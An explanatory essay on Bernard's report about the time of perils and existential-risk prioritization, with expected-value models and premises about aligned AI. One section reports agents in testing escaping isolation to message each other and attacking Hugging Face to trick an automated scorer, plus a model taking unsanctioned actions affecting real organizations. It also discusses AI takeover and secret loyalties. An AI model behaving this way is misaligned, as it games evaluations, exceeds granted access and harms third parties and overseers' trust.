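# "Charting the Precipice": David Rhys Bernard on the time of perils and the case for prioritizing existential risk

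## The time of perils and the question Bernard's report asks

The time of perils is a hypothetical period during which the risk of human extinction is unusually high. The time of perils hypothesis is the claim that humanity is living through such a period now and that, if humanity survives it, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. In *Charting the precipice*, David Rhys Bernard (2023) examined a popular argument that depends on this hypothesis. According to the argument, lowering the risk of extinction, above all the risk from artificial intelligence, is worth vastly more than anything else a donor could pay for. Bernard wrote the report for Rethink Priorities, a think tank that studies where money and effort do the most good.

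### Existential risk and expected value

In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines existential risks as risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the obvious case, but a permanent collapse of civilization or an inescapable dystopia would also count. A new dark age, however terrible, would not count if humanity eventually recovered. Researchers who have calculated the value of lowering existential risk mostly simplify by treating every existential catastrophe as extinction, after which nothing of value happens.

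Ord's best guess is that existential risk was about one in a hundred for the whole of the twentieth century and is about one in six for this one. In a 2019 talk, *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, he used the fossil record to argue that all natural risks together contribute no more than about one in 10,000 per century. The one-in-six figure is a considered judgement that Ord is open to revising. Others have made roughly similar guesses. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) cites a median estimate of 19% for extinction by 2100 among participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford, and a 50% estimate from the astronomer Martin Rees, though Rees was estimating the collapse of civilization, which humanity might survive. Thorstad calls the view that the risk this century is very high "existential risk pessimism", and he sets the risk at 20% in his examples.

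To compare work on such risks with, say, malaria prevention, people usually calculate each option's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In an example on Rethink Priorities' *Publications* page, one option has a 99% chance of saving 10 people and the other has a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The first has an expected value of 9.9 lives and the second 12, so someone who always maximizes expected value picks the second, despite its 99% chance of saving nobody.

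The example is mild, but under this rule a large enough payoff makes up for any probability, however small. In *Causes and uncertainty*, Bob Fischer and Hayley Clatterbuck (2023) describe a stranger who claims magical powers and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow in exchange for your wallet today. If the reward is big enough, under the rule you should hand the wallet over. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting tiny probabilities of enormous value decide what to do. The same reasoning can apply to the far future, because a civilization that lasts another million years would contain so many people that a very small increase in its chance of lasting that long can outweigh a certain benefit to people alive now.

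### Where the idea came from

The phrase "the time of perils" comes from an often-quoted passage in Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). Sagan imagined many planets on which intelligent life evolves, discovers science, and gains the power to save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some of these civilizations set limits on what they may do and make it through this period, while others perish. Elsewhere in the book, Sagan wrote that the technology that lets a species wipe itself out also lets it travel to other planets, and that both powers have arrived within the same few centuries. Someone who landed on Earth at a random moment in its history would have less than one chance in ten million of arriving during those centuries.

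The philosopher Derek Parfit held a similar view. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (William MacAskill, 2020) traces it through two of Parfit's books. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit called the next few centuries the most important in human history. In *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history" and expected humanity to survive its most dangerous period if it acted wisely. MacAskill believes that Sagan influenced Parfit, although Parfit first stated the view ten years before *Pale Blue Dot*. He also notes that Parfit never argued for the claim in print. In a 2015 talk, however, Parfit did argue that once people have spread through space, a disaster on one planet can no longer kill everyone.

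Ord developed these remarks into a book-length argument. He dates the dangerous period from the first atomic bomb, attributes it to humanity's power growing faster than its wisdom, and calls it the Precipice. He argues that it must be short because humanity cannot survive many centuries with a one-in-six risk of catastrophe in each. Within a few centuries, either people will reduce the risk or a catastrophe will happen.

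That argument shows that a period of very high risk must be short, if only because extinction would end it. It doesn't follow that the survivors would then enjoy low risk for millions of years. Ord is hopeful that they would, arguing that humans cause the largest risks and so can also remove them, but this argument is much looser than the first.

### Why it matters whether the risk falls

Ord points out that if existential risk settled at one in a million per century, humanity could expect about a million centuries before something went wrong. By the same arithmetic, a constant risk of one in six gives an average of six centuries. Preventing an extinction this century would therefore give humanity a few hundred more years if the risk afterwards stays at one in six, but a hundred million if it drops to one in a million.

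This is why people who regard existential risk as the overriding priority need the second half of the hypothesis as much as the first. MacAskill argues that if extinction risk is high and stays high indefinitely, we should not expect a very long future, and we lose the grounds for thinking that reducing the risk is enormously valuable. He adds that somebody must also be able to reduce the risk. A high risk that no one could lower would give nobody a reason to act.

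Risk does not have to fall to zero after the time of perils. Ord calls the goal existential security. In a passage quoted in the forum post *What is existential security?*, he describes it as bringing the risk down to a very low level and then reducing it a little further as the centuries go by. The risk has to keep falling because even a small constant risk makes catastrophe nearly certain over a long enough time.

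### The report and the TOP case

Bernard posted *Charting the precipice* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 24 October 2023. (Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.) It was the sixth of ten posts in a sequence by Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations Team, "Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation", or CURVE. The practical question behind the sequence was how to divide resources between global health, animal welfare and existential risk. The team wanted to consider alternatives to maximizing expected value, and to find out whether someone who does maximize it must put existential risk ahead of everything else.

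Bernard's report serves the second aim. So does another report in the sequence, which counts only the next few generations. Fischer and Clatterbuck summarize its finding as follows: work on existential risk does about as well as work for animals and is probably no more than ten times as cost-effective as global health. Ten times is a lot, but it is far less than the overwhelming superiority some people claim. Supporting that stronger claim requires counting the far future too, and people usually do this by appealing to the time of perils.

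Bernard calls the argument "the TOP case", from the initials of "time of perils". According to this argument, existential risk is high today, mostly because developers may build powerful AI that is misaligned, meaning that its aims don't fit human values. If they instead build and deploy aligned transformative AI, which is AI powerful enough to change civilization at least as much as the industrial revolution did, that system will be no threat itself and will most likely deal with the other threats, including engineered pandemics. It will also help people settle space, which will make civilization hard to destroy. A very long, very large and very good future will follow. If developers fail, humanity will probably die out or permanently lose its chance of such a future. Work on existential risk, particularly from AI, would therefore have a far higher expected value than work on any other cause.

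Bernard reduces this to four claims:

1. Existential risk is high now, and people can reduce it.
2. Deploying aligned transformative AI will bring the risk down to a very low level and keep it there.
3. Reducing the risk will lead to a very long and large future of positive value.
4. Morality gives overwhelming weight to bringing that future about.

Any of the four claims can be false while the others are true. Even if alignment succeeds, the second is false if AI makes people richer but not safer, or if it speeds up the invention of other dangerous technologies. The third is doubtful if people never settle space, or if the suffering of farmed and wild animals outweighs the good in human lives. The fourth is about which outcomes are better, so it doesn't establish what anyone ought to do without a further principle, such as maximizing expected value. Bernard leaves the debate over that principle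 to other parts of the sequence. He wrote in the comments under his post that his confidence in the second claim feels most fragile.

Bernard quotes Ord, Nick Bostrom, Carl Shulman and others as endorsing elements of the argument, but he does not attribute the whole of it to anyone. The quotation from Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, shows how selective the AI version is. Shulman thinks it quite likely that the rate of existential catastrophe will approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives.

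The EA Forum's *Time of perils* page gives Shulman's seven reasons in full, but Bernard quotes only the sixth, aligned AI. AI does not appear in the first five, which include cheap detection of pathogens and local production that can regrow after a disruption.

Defenders of the TOP case do not have to think that this future is the most likely one. Bernard grants that even a 10% chance that the case is right could give work on existential risk a much higher expected value than other causes, because so many lives are at stake. The dispute is therefore over how low the probability is, and how low it can go before we should stop basing decisions on it.

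### What Bernard claims

Bernard breaks the four claims down into 18 premises and discusses the uncertainties around each, but he does not defend a probability for any of them. He calls the work a "brainstorming exercise" and treats the premises as placeholders. He says they do not form a logical argument and that a reader could reasonably drop some of them. He also admits that he is somewhat unclear about how valuable a future must be to count as overwhelmingly valuable.

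Bernard thinks it reasonable to give this version of the argument a low probability, since it may need many uncertain premises to hold at once. He concludes that someone who justified work on existential risk by this version alone would have to be comfortable acting on probabilities below 1%, and might have to accept fanaticism. The 1% figure deserves some caution because he does not derive it from estimates of the premises. His only calculation is an illustration in a footnote, and he warns readers to put little weight on its numbers.

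A probability slightly below 1% is also well above the tiny probabilities that make fanaticism troubling. Bernard treats small probabilities as part of the argument and fanaticism as only a possibility. Fischer and Clatterbuck blur this distinction a little when they introduce his report, writing that the probability is low enough that betting on existential risk for this reason "may amount to fanaticism".

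His conclusion also covers only one argument. In a footnote, he leaves two others open: one in which the time of perils ends by some route other than AI, and one that makes the case for prioritizing existential risk by counting only the next few generations. A reader who rejects the argument he examines could still accept either.

### Who calculated what

*Charting the precipice* is a qualitative list of premises, and Bernard ends it by asking for "more formal models" of the time of perils. The report is easy to mistake for a model of existential risk, partly because an actual model appeared in the same sequence a day earlier.

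The calculations come from work that began with a simple model of Ord's. Thorstad used it to test what he calls the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk have astronomical value. He found that high risk by itself tends to undermine the thesis, and that the most promising way to save it is a time of perils that is short and followed by very low risk. In *How bad would human extinction be?* (2023), Arvo Muñoz Morán extended the model to 20 combinations of risk and growth in value, and found vast value in only some of them. Bernard instead asked what would have to be true for humanity to be on the favourable path.

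A reader asked him in the comments where Thorstad's work ended and his began, and suggested that Thorstad had shown how much depends on the hypothesis without investigating whether it is true. Bernard's reply was more generous to Thorstad than that. Thorstad, he wrote, argues that the time of perils is the most plausible way to believe both that risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. He then examines arguments that the risk will fall, from space settlement and from economic growth, and finds them too weak. (The published paper also covers a third, from growing wisdom.)

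That left the argument based on AI. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad had criticized only arguments that do not appeal to AI, and in the later paper he set the AI argument aside as too difficult to address in the space available. Bernard agreed that it was fair to see his report as starting from that point, but said he chose the AI argument because it seemed to be the version that existential risk researchers found most compelling.

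## How the value of reducing risk depends on the path of risk

Thorstad and Muñoz Morán both start from a model that Thorstad calls the Simple Model and credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In this model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value happens after extinction.

### Constant risk

The coming century adds v to the total if humanity survives it, which has probability 1 − r. The century after that adds v with probability (1 − r)^2, because humanity has to survive both, and so on without end. The expected value of the future is the sum of this series:

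v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only 4v, the value of four centuries like this one. At 0.1% per century, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f of its level and leaves every later risk alone. This is a relative reduction: a 10% cut takes a risk of 20% down to 18%. The chance of surviving the century goes up by fr. Survival is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which comes to v/r. Multiplying the extra chance by what it is worth makes r cancel:

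fr × v/r = fv

A 10% cut in this century's risk is therefore worth a tenth of a century's value, whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%. At 20%, the cut adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth 5v. At 0.2%, it adds only 0.02 percentage points, but survival is worth 500v. Even removing that risk entirely is worth no more than v. Thorstad concludes in *High risk, low reward* that, on this model, existential risk pessimism gives no extra reason to work on the risk and the astronomical value thesis is false.

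Going from 20% to 10% may be harder than going from 2% to 1%, which would be a reason to compare absolute reductions, measured in percentage points. That comparison is worse for the pessimist, because a one-point cut is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%. The most any cut can be worth is still v, the value of eliminating the risk entirely.

Growth in value raises the limit on what reducing risk can be worth. Future centuries may hold more people with better lives, so Thorstad tries a linear version, in which the Nth century from now is worth N times the present one, and a quadratic version, in which it is worth N^2 times as much. A relative cut in risk is then worth fv/r under linear growth and fv(2 − r)/r^2 under quadratic growth. At 20% risk, a 10% cut is worth 0.5v under linear growth and 4.5v under quadratic growth, while at 0.2% risk the same cut is worth 50v and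 49,950v. Growth adds value only if people survive to benefit from it, so a high risk removes more value when growth is faster.

The pessimist's argument also fails if the reduction in risk lasts. If every century has the same value v and a 20% risk, cutting that risk by 10% in every future century is worth five-ninths of v, and cutting it by 90% is worth 45v.

### A time of perils

Thorstad then lets the risk fall. The high risk r lasts for N centuries, counting this one, and afterwards drops to a post-peril level r_l. A world already at that level would be worth V_SAFE = v(1 − r_l)/r_l, by the same sum as before. A relative cut of f in this century's risk alone is now worth

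fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) V_SAFE

The part before the plus sign is the value gained during the perilous centuries, which is always less than v. The part after it, which Thorstad calls the crucial factor, is the extra chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the other perilous centuries, times the value of the safe future.

Take a risk of 20%, a cut of 10% and a perilous period of two centuries. The cut adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving this century, and humanity then has an 80% chance of getting through the next, so the chance of reaching safety rises by 1.6 points. If the post-peril risk is 0.1%, safety is worth 999v and the cut is worth 16v. If it is 0.01%, the cut is worth 160v. (In the prose of the paper's penultimate draft, Thorstad attaches the figure of 160 centuries to a post-peril risk of 0.1%, but his formula and his table both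 give 16.)

*High risk, low reward* tabulates the value of this 10% cut for longer perils as well:

| Post-peril risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

With 20 perilous centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.1%, the value falls to 0.4v, because even if humanity survives this century, it has only about a 1.4% chance of surviving the other nineteen. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Both can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first should spend heavily on surviving the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever she does and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

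So the peril has to be short and the later risk very low. But Thorstad's more general theme, that pessimism lowers the value of reducing risk, doesn't carry over to a short time of perils. The crucial factor contains r(1 − r)^(N−1), which rises with r until r reaches 1/N and then falls. For a two-century peril, the peak is at a risk of 50%. If the post-peril risk is 0.1%, raising the risk during those two centuries from 2% to 20% increases the value of a 10% relative cut from about 2v to 16v. For a 20-century peril, the peak is at 5%, so a 20% risk is well past it. Pessimism still lowers the value of absolute cuts, but not by much when the peril is short. Over two centuries, a cut of one percentage point is worth about 9.8v at a 2% risk and 8v at 20%.

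Real projects would presumably cut all extinction risk by far less than 10%. In the case above where a 10% cut is worth 16v, cutting 0.01% of the risk is worth 0.016v, or 1.6 years of value for the whole world at its present level. That is a lot of good, but whether it is "astronomical" depends on what happens to value after the peril ends.

### Years, filters and persistence

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán models risk by year instead of by century, partly because centuries are too coarse for questions about when advanced AI will arrive. Each year can have its own risk and its own value, and the expected value of the future is the sum of each year's value times the chance of surviving to enjoy it. He combines four paths of risk with five paths of value to get his 20 scenarios.

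The four paths of risk are constant risk, a time of perils, exponentially declining risk, and two "great filters", which are periods of unusually high risk, each followed by a safer one. A time of perils is the case with exactly one filter. Muñoz Morán suggests that if AI is the first filter, later ones might be a dying sun or unfriendly aliens. He calls the great filters hypothesis more plausible than the time of perils because it is more general, which is true only in the sense that it includes the time of perils as one possibility.

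He also varies persistence, which is how long an action keeps lowering risk. A law that the next government repeals might lower it for five years, while an asteroid shield might lower it for thousands.

In Bernard's example, the annual risk is 0.2229% for a century, which adds up to 20%, and 0.01% a year after that. He assumes that value stays constant and that the universe ends after 10,000 years. Without any action, the future is worth about 5,117 years of the present world. Halving the risk for the first five years raises the chance of surviving them by a little over half a percentage point. This increases the future's value to about 5,145 years, a gain of 28.6 years.

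Halving the risk is still a lot to ask. For his main results, Muñoz Morán uses a relative cut of 0.01%. These are Muñoz Morán's values for a cut of that size lasting five years, in years of present value:

| Path of risk | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
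| Two great filters | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Exponential decline | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

The top left figure is the Simple Model again: 0.01% of five years, or a little over four hours of the world as it is. A time of perils alone raises this to about three days. Cubic growth alone, which might fit a civilization spreading through space in every direction, raises it to four months. The two together give 54,600 years, about 110 million times the starting figure. Neither does much without the other, because cubic growth takes a long time to become enormous and a constant high risk rarely allows that much time. (Some figures in Muñoz Morán's text don't match his table. He writes that, in a time of perils, cubic growth multiplies the value by 11 million compared with constant value, but the table gives about six million. He also puts the top of the range at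 two billion years for actions that last up to 50 years, where the table has 546,000.)

In the logistic column, value grows explosively at first and then levels off at a cap. Under Muñoz Morán's settings, this makes the tiny cut worth 180 years even if the risk never falls, because people can enjoy a lot of value before extinction if the explosive growth comes soon enough. A time of perils still multiplies the result by almost 50. The slow exponential decline hardly improves on constant risk in any column, so an eventual fall in risk isn't enough to make the cut much more valuable.

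A second great filter reduces the value by less than a fifth when the action's effect lasts five years. When the effect lasts 2,000 years, the value is higher with two filters than with one, presumably because the action then lowers the risk during the second filter too. Longer persistence always helps, but with diminishing returns. In a time of perils with cubic growth, extending the effect from five years to 50 multiplies the value by ten, while extending it from 50 to 500 multiplies it by another 2.4. Muñoz Morán doubts that effects often last beyond 50 years, because politics and technology change and someone else might have done the same thing a few years later.

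### Whether finite values keep one scenario from dominating

Muñoz Morán also proves that the value of reducing risk is finite in his scenarios, even if the universe never ends. He infers that if we give a scenario minuscule credence, it "won't overshadow the collective view".

Finite values don't prevent an unlikely scenario from dominating the expected value. They do rule out an infinite value, which would outweigh everything else at any probability above zero, but the values in Bernard's table are far enough apart for a very small probability to have the same effect in practice. Suppose someone is almost certain of constant risk and constant value, but gives a one-in-a-million chance to a time of perils with cubic growth. The time of perils adds about 0.055 years to the expected value of the cut, over 100 times as much as the scenario she is almost certain of. Her credence in it would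 have to fall to about one in 110 million before the two contributions were equal.

The proof also requires the risk to settle above zero. Muñoz Morán acknowledges in a footnote that it fails if risk decays exponentially to zero, or if value grows exponentially without a cap. If the annual risks shrink fast enough, humanity has a nonzero chance of never dying out, and in an endless universe that chance has infinite value. Ord's existential security, in which risk keeps falling, could be such a path. Thorstad doubts that anyone can bring about infinite value, because humanity can reach only a finite amount of space.

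### Whether surviving now secures the future

In all these models, an action lowers the risk for a while, and humanity still faces whatever risk comes later. Estimates of the stakes often leave out this later risk. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10^16 future lives. He concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives.

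Thorstad (2023) objects in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that this works only for cumulative risk, the chance that extinction happens at any point in the billion years. For humanity to have even one chance in a hundred million of lasting that long, the risk per century must be no more than about two in a million, which is around 100,000 times lower than the pessimist's figure for this century. A tiny reduction in cumulative risk therefore requires an enormous reduction in risk per century, mostly in centuries that people alive today can hardly influence.

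Ord replied in the comments under the forum version of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that Bostrom's action doesn't have to cause the fall in risk. He thinks a one-in-a-million chance that the risk falls anyway is enough. Very low risks do occur in nature, since the nautilus family has survived for 500 million years. Thorstad's own formula supports Ord here, because the action in it changes only this century's risk and gets nearly all its value from a later fall that it didn't cause.

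Thorstad's point about background risk is harder to answer. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefits of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1%, assuming that humanity otherwise lasts a million years. On the highest of their three estimates of the danger, saving a year of life costs between 12.5 cents and $5. But if the programme saves humanity from a pandemic, something else could still wipe it out. When Thorstad assumes a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the programme lowers the risk for only one century, the cost is $250 to $1,000, compared with roughly $100 for the best global health charities.

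Ord agrees that a lasting high risk has this effect, and notes that he made broadly the same point in *The Precipice*, but he disputes that leaving it out was a mistake. If humanity has even a one in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus, its expected lifespan is over a million years. He thinks a better criticism would be that very improbable outcomes account for most of such averages, and that we should perhaps be suspicious of expected value in these cases.

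The third mistake Thorstad identifies concerns population. Demographers' projections, extended far into the future, suggest that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, whether or not humanity goes extinct.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that corrections like these are too small to matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a state of almost no risk is attainable, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills humanity on the way there. Preventing an extinction is then worth a hundredth of what it would be if safety were guaranteed. He considers a factor of 100 negligible next to 10^52 future lives, one of Bostrom's larger estimates. He makes the same argument about population, where a 1% chance that people fill the available space reduces the value by only another factor of 100.

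His arithmetic is fine, but Thorstad had deliberately left the time of perils out of most of the paper, and the reply mostly puts it back. The two 10% figures are suppositions, and they don't establish how much credence the hypothesis deserves. A commenter, mhendric, observed that the case for reducing risk used to need dangerous technology and a large future, and now also needs a technology that can remove all the other dangers. Bentham's Bulldog has a second argument, which doesn't depend on safety: even a civilization bound to destroy itself within 10,000 years might first create enormous value, perhaps in digital minds. This argument is much like Muñoz Morán's logistic column, and it needs the explosion in value to come early.

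A more radical objection is that an action might prevent extinction this year only for it to happen the next. Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, argues that lowering the risk shifts probability away from worlds with almost no future, but probably mostly towards worlds that are only slightly better, such as one where the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049. He compares this to a pen that disappears from your desk while you are out for ten minutes, which is probably still somewhere in the house, not millions of kilometres away. The philosopher Richard Chappell has replied that some actions that prevent extinction would delay it only briefly, but others would lead to a very long future, and the high expected value comes from those.

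The commenter tobycrisford stated the problem with Grilo's argument more precisely. The chance of reaching the distant future is the chance of surviving this year, times the chance of surviving next year if we survive this one, and so on. Raising the first chance raises the whole product in proportion, unless the later chances fall by just enough to cancel the gain. tobycrisford asked why becoming safer in 2025 would make people less safe in 2026. Grilo replied that he didn't expect anyone to get worse at managing risks, but that shifting probability towards vastly better worlds is vastly harder. He added that no intervention with measured effects seems to make a difference for more than a few centuries.

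Tobycrisford has the stronger argument, since the Simple Model already counts the ordinary danger of dying out a year later. But the later numbers could be lower for another reason. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also disagreed with Grilo, acknowledged that someone who nearly dies may have been in a dangerous situation to begin with, and may still be in it. The same could be true of humanity. If we don't know how dangerous the world is, the cases in which an action prevents extinction will tend to be the more dangerous ones, where the chance of surviving the following centuries is below average. A formula with a single known value of r leaves this out, and so overstates the value of preventing extinction.

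## Bernard's eighteen premises

Thorstad's and Muñoz Morán's calculations assume a path of risk. Bernard's 18 premises concern whether aligned AI would put humanity on the favourable path. They fall into four groups, one for each main claim of the time of perils case.

### High risk now

Bernard took the first five premises from Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which breaks the argument for an AI catastrophe into steps and gives each a probability. Bernard added the sixth.

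1. Developers will be able to build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its strategic position.
2. They will have strong incentives to deploy it.
3. Aligned AI will be much harder to build than misaligned AI.
4. Developers will deploy some misaligned AI, and it will seek power.
5. Some of these systems will permanently disempower all of humanity.
6. Other existential risks are significant, but they don't make extinction certain before aligned AI arrives.

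Carlsmith counts an AI as capable only if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. The step from misalignment to power-seeking depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. A capable AI with the wrong goals would therefore probably seek it.

In 2023, Bernard allowed that such AI might never arrive, because it might need too many resources or run into unsolvable technical problems. This doubt looks much weaker now that developers run large numbers of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, and AI is speeding up AI research. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice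 as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

Bernard had doubts about deployment because governments might ban such systems or keep them for themselves. He also thought alignment might be easy, citing the researcher John Wentworth's 2020 estimate of a roughly 10% chance that AI would end up aligned by default, as well as language models' ability to interpret vague instructions sensibly. He found little empirical evidence of power-seeking in public models. Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), published the same month, found no public examples of misaligned AI seeking power.

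In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. An AI can therefore understand what people want without acting on it, which makes language models' grasp of instructions less reassuring than it looked in 2023. The attack also happened during testing, which supports Bernard's remark that AI might become dangerous before anyone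 deploys it.

As instrumental convergence predicts, the agents took access that nobody had given them because it was useful for another goal, though that goal was only a test score. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover, but she acknowledges that the agents made little effort to be sneaky or to plan for the long term. The incident is good evidence that misaligned AI will sometimes seek power on a small scale, but much weaker evidence that AI will try to take lasting control or that it would succeed.

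Other tests have had similar results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute. Severe cases seem rare, though. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic scanned about 481 million of its own transcripts and found four break-ins to real systems, all of which it already knew about, and nothing else as serious.

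Anthropic concluded in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave low risk as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If limited capability keeps the risk low, the risk will rise as models improve, unless alignment or safeguards improve too.

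This leaves open whether AI could permanently disempower everyone. Bernard suggests that a misaligned AI might remain like a powerful state, which pursues its own interests without defeating all other states. In a forecasting tournament he cites, experts and skilled forecasters judged extinction from AI to be ten to a hundred times less likely than a global catastrophe from AI. The difference matters because a world that recovers from a catastrophe can still have a vast future.

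He worries that one of the remaining risks might kill everyone before aligned AI exists, for instance if engineered diseases became much easier to spread than to stop. A commenter asked why the argument needed these risks to be significant, since AI alone could make the present dangerous. Bernard agreed that the argument works without them, and said he had included them because people who hold this view tend to worry about them.

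### AI that lowers the risk and keeps it low

The next five premises concern what happens once developers have built aligned AI.

7. It will be capable enough to solve the other existential risks.
8. It will also eliminate the risk from misaligned AI.
9. It will stay aligned indefinitely.
10. No bad actors will ever control AI that is merely intent-aligned, meaning that it does whatever its developers or controllers intend.
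11. There are no unknown unknowns: people, or at least their AI systems, will recognize every existential risk in time to deal with it.

Bernard's confidence is most fragile on these premises. Each one only requires one source of post-peril risk to become very low, though words like "indefinitely" and "ever" make the premises look almost impossible to satisfy.

Suppose each of the five sources still poses a 0.1% risk per century, about 0.5% in total. In Thorstad's example of a two-century peril with 20% risk, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 3v, compared with 16v if only one of these sources remains. But if one source still poses a 1% risk, the value is at most 1.6v, even if the other four pose none. The value may therefore be small even if four of the five premises hold.

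Bernard's main doubt about solving the other risks (7) is that nearly eliminating them may take far more powerful AI than merely reducing them. He sees two ways to reach safety from engineered diseases. Technology might not favour attackers. If it does, AI would have to stop anyone from using such weapons, which might take more surveillance than people would accept. He also mentions supervolcanoes, gamma-ray bursts and wars between great powers.

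Natural risks are less troubling than war. Ord puts all natural risks together at one in 10,000 per century, so even if AI left them unsolved, humanity could still expect to survive these risks alone for about a million years. AI could make war more likely, for example by speeding up an arms race. Developers may also have to give up some capability to keep AI aligned, and the aligned AI may be too weak to solve the other risks.

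Building an aligned AI doesn't stop somebody else from building a misaligned one (8). Bernard takes *AGI and lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, to suggest that a dominant aligned AI could probably withstand misaligned rivals. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can.) A lot depends on the aligned AI being dominant, because if several companies and countries have AI of similar strength, no one system can suppress the rest. If one system can, people may have given up a lot of freedom to put it in that position, and Bernard leaves open how much would be too much.

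Lasting alignment (9) requires protection from tampering and from value drift, in which the AI's aims gradually diverge from humanity's. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly and to build institutions that would probably pursue them for at least millions of years. One reason to take this seriously is that computers, unlike human traditions, can copy information exactly and check it for errors. Their case is also more careful than earlier ones. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this could be the most important century ever, called his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes.

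Still, showing that values can be preserved doesn't show that anyone will preserve them, and the same methods would preserve bad values just as well. Bernard's definition also measures drift against the values of humanity "at the time", so an AI that perfectly preserves the values of 2030 will count as drifting if human values change. An AI that follows the changes avoids this, but then perfect preservation can't be what keeps it aligned.

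Bernard's bad actors (10) include terrorists and people who use AI to take a larger share of the world's wealth without adding to it. They also include well-meaning people who don't want to settle space, because under the TOP case a small, contented civilization on Earth would waste most of humanity's potential. The forum post *Here Are The Pathways* describes ways to seize power with AI, including secret loyalties, hidden objectives that make an AI favour a particular person or group. A dictatorship that lasted for millions of years would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, but it would count as a success in the calculations where extinction is the only failure.

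In the comments, Bernard called "no unknown unknowns" (11) the least plausible premise of the group, because new technologies may keep bringing new dangers, perhaps without end. Species that lasted for millions of years survived unknown natural dangers as well as known ones, so the fossil record is somewhat reassuring about natural dangers, but not about technologies that nobody has invented yet.

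### A big, good future

If humanity survives and the risk stays low, the argument still requires the future to be worth having.

12. Aligned AI will produce a lot of value.
13. The lives of humans and their descendants will be good.
14. Animal lives will not be too bad.
15. Digital minds will matter morally, and their lives will not be too bad either.
16. Humanity will not encounter aliens.

Bernard considers two main sources of vast value, which are settling space and creating huge numbers of digital minds (minds that run on computers). AI that can prevent extinction may still be unable to solve the problems of space travel. People might also disagree about these projects. For example, a broad coalition might want AI to prevent extinction but disagree about whether to settle other planets, and an AI aligned with the whole coalition might then not settle them.

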